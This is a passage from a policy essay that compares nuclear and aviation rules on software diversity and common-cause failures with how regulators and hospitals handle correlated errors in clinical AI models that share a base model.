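A regulator also has to decide what counts as different. By 1996, Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidelines assumed that two digital systems were diverse enough if they came from different vendors, even if they did the same job. In the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a committee of scientists and engineers supported the commission's general policy but rejected this assumption, calling it "nameplate" diversity.

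The committee relied mainly on the experiments with independently written programs, but it also gave an example from ordinary mathematics software. In 1990, users asked five packages to integrate √(x + 1/x − 2) from 0 to 1. The answer is 4/3, but four of the packages gave −4/3, which is impossible because the square root is never negative. Different groups had developed the packages separately, in different programming languages and countries.

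The committee concluded that knowing whether two programs share a vendor, design team or programming language isn't enough to prove whether they will fail together or independently. It had more confidence in functional diversity, in which the two systems do different jobs. In medicine, that could mean checking a scan-reading model's result with a blood test instead of a second model that reads the same scan.

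The committee also found no generally effective way to evaluate the diversity between two programs that do the same job. Hospitals can count the errors that clinical models share, so a health regulator could ask for a measurement instead of the written argument the NRC had to rely on.

### Why the NRC allowed alternatives in 2023

Benner and Arndt, two NRC officials, describe the industry's frustration with the digital policy in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure and where it goes from here* (2021). Plants needed to replace ageing analog equipment, but in 2006 industry representatives told the commissioners they were worried about getting digital safety systems licensed. Many later said they were reluctant to apply for approval unless reviews became faster and more predictable. The NRC responded with two rounds of reforms to its guidance but kept the basic policy.

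These delays made plants less safe if the new equipment was better. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, Dorman (2022), the NRC's top staff official, accepted that digital controls increase reliability even though they can introduce new common causes of failure. He asked the commissioners to change the policy, which required a diverse backup for an important safety function whenever a common failure could disable it, even if the added risk could be shown to be small. Dorman wrote that digital design and methods of calculating risk were now mature enough to allow more flexibility.

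The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on May 25, 2023. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) sets out the new text. An applicant must still look for common-cause failures and analyse each one. But it can now show that a failure is reasonably preventable, that other measures would limit the harm, or that the risk is not significant. More serious failures require stronger evidence. If the risk is significant and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate, it must provide a diverse backup.

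Plants must still have independent displays and controls for operators. Dorman's staff had declined to make this requirement depend on risk, because operators couldn't step in after a software failure without those controls. But the final version lets an applicant propose another approach if the plant would be equally safe.

For the most important systems, the staff also would not accept a calculation that good design had made a common-cause software failure less likely, because there was too little experience to support such a number. Applicants can instead use a bounding assessment, in which they assume a deliberately high probability of failure and calculate how much the plant's risk would rise.

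Hospitals could use the same method, since nobody knows how often a shared model will fail. Suppose a model helps to read 2,000 head scans a week, 60 of which show a bleed. The health system assumes that a faulty update makes the model miss every bleed and that radiologists still catch 70% of them. That would leave 18 bleeds a week undiagnosed. The total would be 36 if checks found the fault after two weeks, and about 940 if nobody noticed it for a year. A regulator could accept either faster detection or a second reader to reduce the harm, without estimating how likely the fault is.

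### Airbus and Boeing

Aviation regulators did not require diverse software. According to the National Research Council, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidelines at the time, DO-178B, stated that the protection gained by using different versions is usually impossible to measure. Manufacturers therefore normally used diversity in addition to full testing. A company that wanted to do less of the usual work because it had two versions had to persuade the agency to allow it. Airbus and Boeing made different choices, and both got their designs approved.

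*Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, describes the Airbus A320, whose computers move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Each computer has two halves that run differently designed programs on the same inputs. One half sends the commands and the other checks them. If the halves disagree, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The four computers that can control the aircraft's pitch are of two types, with different processors and manufacturers, so they run four different programs in all. The system was designed this way because computers were supposed to make flying safer, and a new kind of failure could have cancelled the gain.

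The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each with three processing channels. In *Boeing B-777*, Bartley (2001), who worked at Boeing, calls the nine channels identical. However, Garlington (1996), writing from a Lockheed address in an online discussion, recalled that Boeing had used one source program, translated by three different compilers for three kinds of processor. Garlington was writing from memory, but the account agrees with the usual description of the 777's processors as dissimilar. Bartley may have meant only that all the channels do the same calculations.

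Different processors and compilers protect the aircraft from a fault in one chip or compiler, but not from a mistake in the source program. Such a mistake would make all nine channels produce the same wrong command, so voting among them would not catch it. Boeing had decided against separate programming teams so that programmers and system engineers could communicate freely.

Boeing did provide a simpler way to fly the aircraft, which Bartley calls direct mode. It uses mainly analog electronics to control the surfaces without the main flight computers. Cables also connect the pilot's controls to two of the wing panels. The A320 has a limited manual backup too. The two companies disagreed about whether to write the main program more than once, but neither relied completely on that program. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent to these backups is staff who can still do the task without the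 model, so any loss of skill from regular AI use is itself a safety problem.

### What health regulators and purchasers ask for

Medical regulators mostly assess one product at a time. The National Research Council noted in 1997 that the FDA's guidance on device software required an analysis of hazards but gave no advice on redundancy or diversity. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is much more detailed, covering training data, accuracy in different groups of patients and monitoring after sale. But a manufacturer doesn't have to show that its model fails on different patients from a competitor's.

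The FDA also said in 2025 that it would explore ways to mark devices that use foundation models, its term for base models, on its public list of AI devices. This could help hospitals see whether two products share a base model, if the FDA named each model and kept the list up to date. The list wouldn't cover the many hospital AI tools that the FDA doesn't regulate as devices.

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, reach is one ground for classifying a base model as a systemic risk. The Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. The provider of a model classified this way must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act places these duties on the provider, so a health system can still use one such model for everything.

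For high-risk systems, the Act requires manufacturers to document any pre-trained systems they got from others and keep the documentation for regulators, but hospitals have no general right to see it. The Act also mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and requires that the people overseeing it be able to stay aware of automation bias. For face recognition and similar ways of identifying people at a distance, the Act generally bars anyone from acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. This is the closest it comes to requiring diversity within a case, and it has no such rule for diagnoses.

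EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to limit the harm from a single fault in a device's software, but the requirement applies to each device separately. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their own devices after sale and report serious incidents. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI note-taking tools makes the organisations that use them responsible for assessing clinical safety and data protection. A hospital and its suppliers could follow all of this without the hospital finding out that two of its products run on the same model.

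The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends formal oversight of AI, local testing, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. Those steps could reveal a shared error, but hospitals don't have to look for one.

None of these documents requires a health system to measure how often its models fail on the same patients, or how often its clinicians repeat a model's errors. They cover base models mainly in the information manufacturers give regulators. US hospitals may soon have even less information if the proposed HTI-5 rule ends the model-card requirement.

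Procurement law sometimes encourages buyers to use more than one supplier, but for reasons other than avoiding correlated errors. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 makes public buyers consider dividing a large contract into lots, which helps smaller companies compete. Buyers who could reasonably divide a contract but don't must explain why. Under these rules, an NHS region could award contracts for its northern and southern hospitals to different sellers and still end up with the same base model in both.

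It is hard to find a health system that bought two AI models for one task so that each would catch the other's mistakes. Health systems more commonly test several products and then choose one. Cleveland Clinic, for example, tried note-taking tools from five companies before it selected Ambience in 2025. Such a trial would be a good opportunity to measure shared errors, since the hospital already has several products in use, but the buyer usually wants to know which one is best.

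### Which conditions health care shares

Nuclear regulators could enforce diversity partly because they had few plants to inspect and a short list of functions to protect. Enforcing it for hospital AI would be harder because there are more sites to inspect and more functions to protect.

| Condition | US nuclear power | US hospital AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Fewer than 100 reactors | About 6,000 hospitals |
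| Functions to protect | A few fixed ones, such as stopping the reaction and cooling the core | Some fixed ones, such as finding a bleed, and many open-ended ones, such as summarising a record |
| Who reviews the main system and its backup together | The NRC | No single body |
| Changes to important systems | Often need the NRC's approval | Sellers may update models frequently |

The large number of hospitals may be the easiest difference to deal with. Regulators don't approve thousands of airliners one by one; they approve each design once, and the approval covers every aircraft of that type. National tests for shared errors could similarly spare hospitals most of the testing.

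The lack of a single reviewer is a bigger obstacle to a diversity requirement in health care. The NRC licenses the whole plant, so it can check whether the same fault would disable both the trip system and its backup. The FDA reviews a product without knowing which other products a hospital will use beside it. An accreditor can visit the hospital but usually can't see what is inside the models. A diversity requirement would need a reviewer who knows both which products a hospital uses and what is inside them, or sellers would have to disclose their base models and training data to hospitals.

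Some parts of medicine already meet most of the conditions for a practical diversity requirement. The World Health Organization recommends that countries diagnose HIV with a sequence of different tests, up to three for a positive diagnosis. Before adopting a sequence, laboratories check whether the tests give false positives on the same blood samples. This amounts to a diversity requirement that includes measuring shared errors. It is practical because the tests have one clear purpose, a national programme can choose the combination, and laboratories can compare the results with a reference. National breast screening programmes have similar advantages, and many already require two people to read every mammogram.
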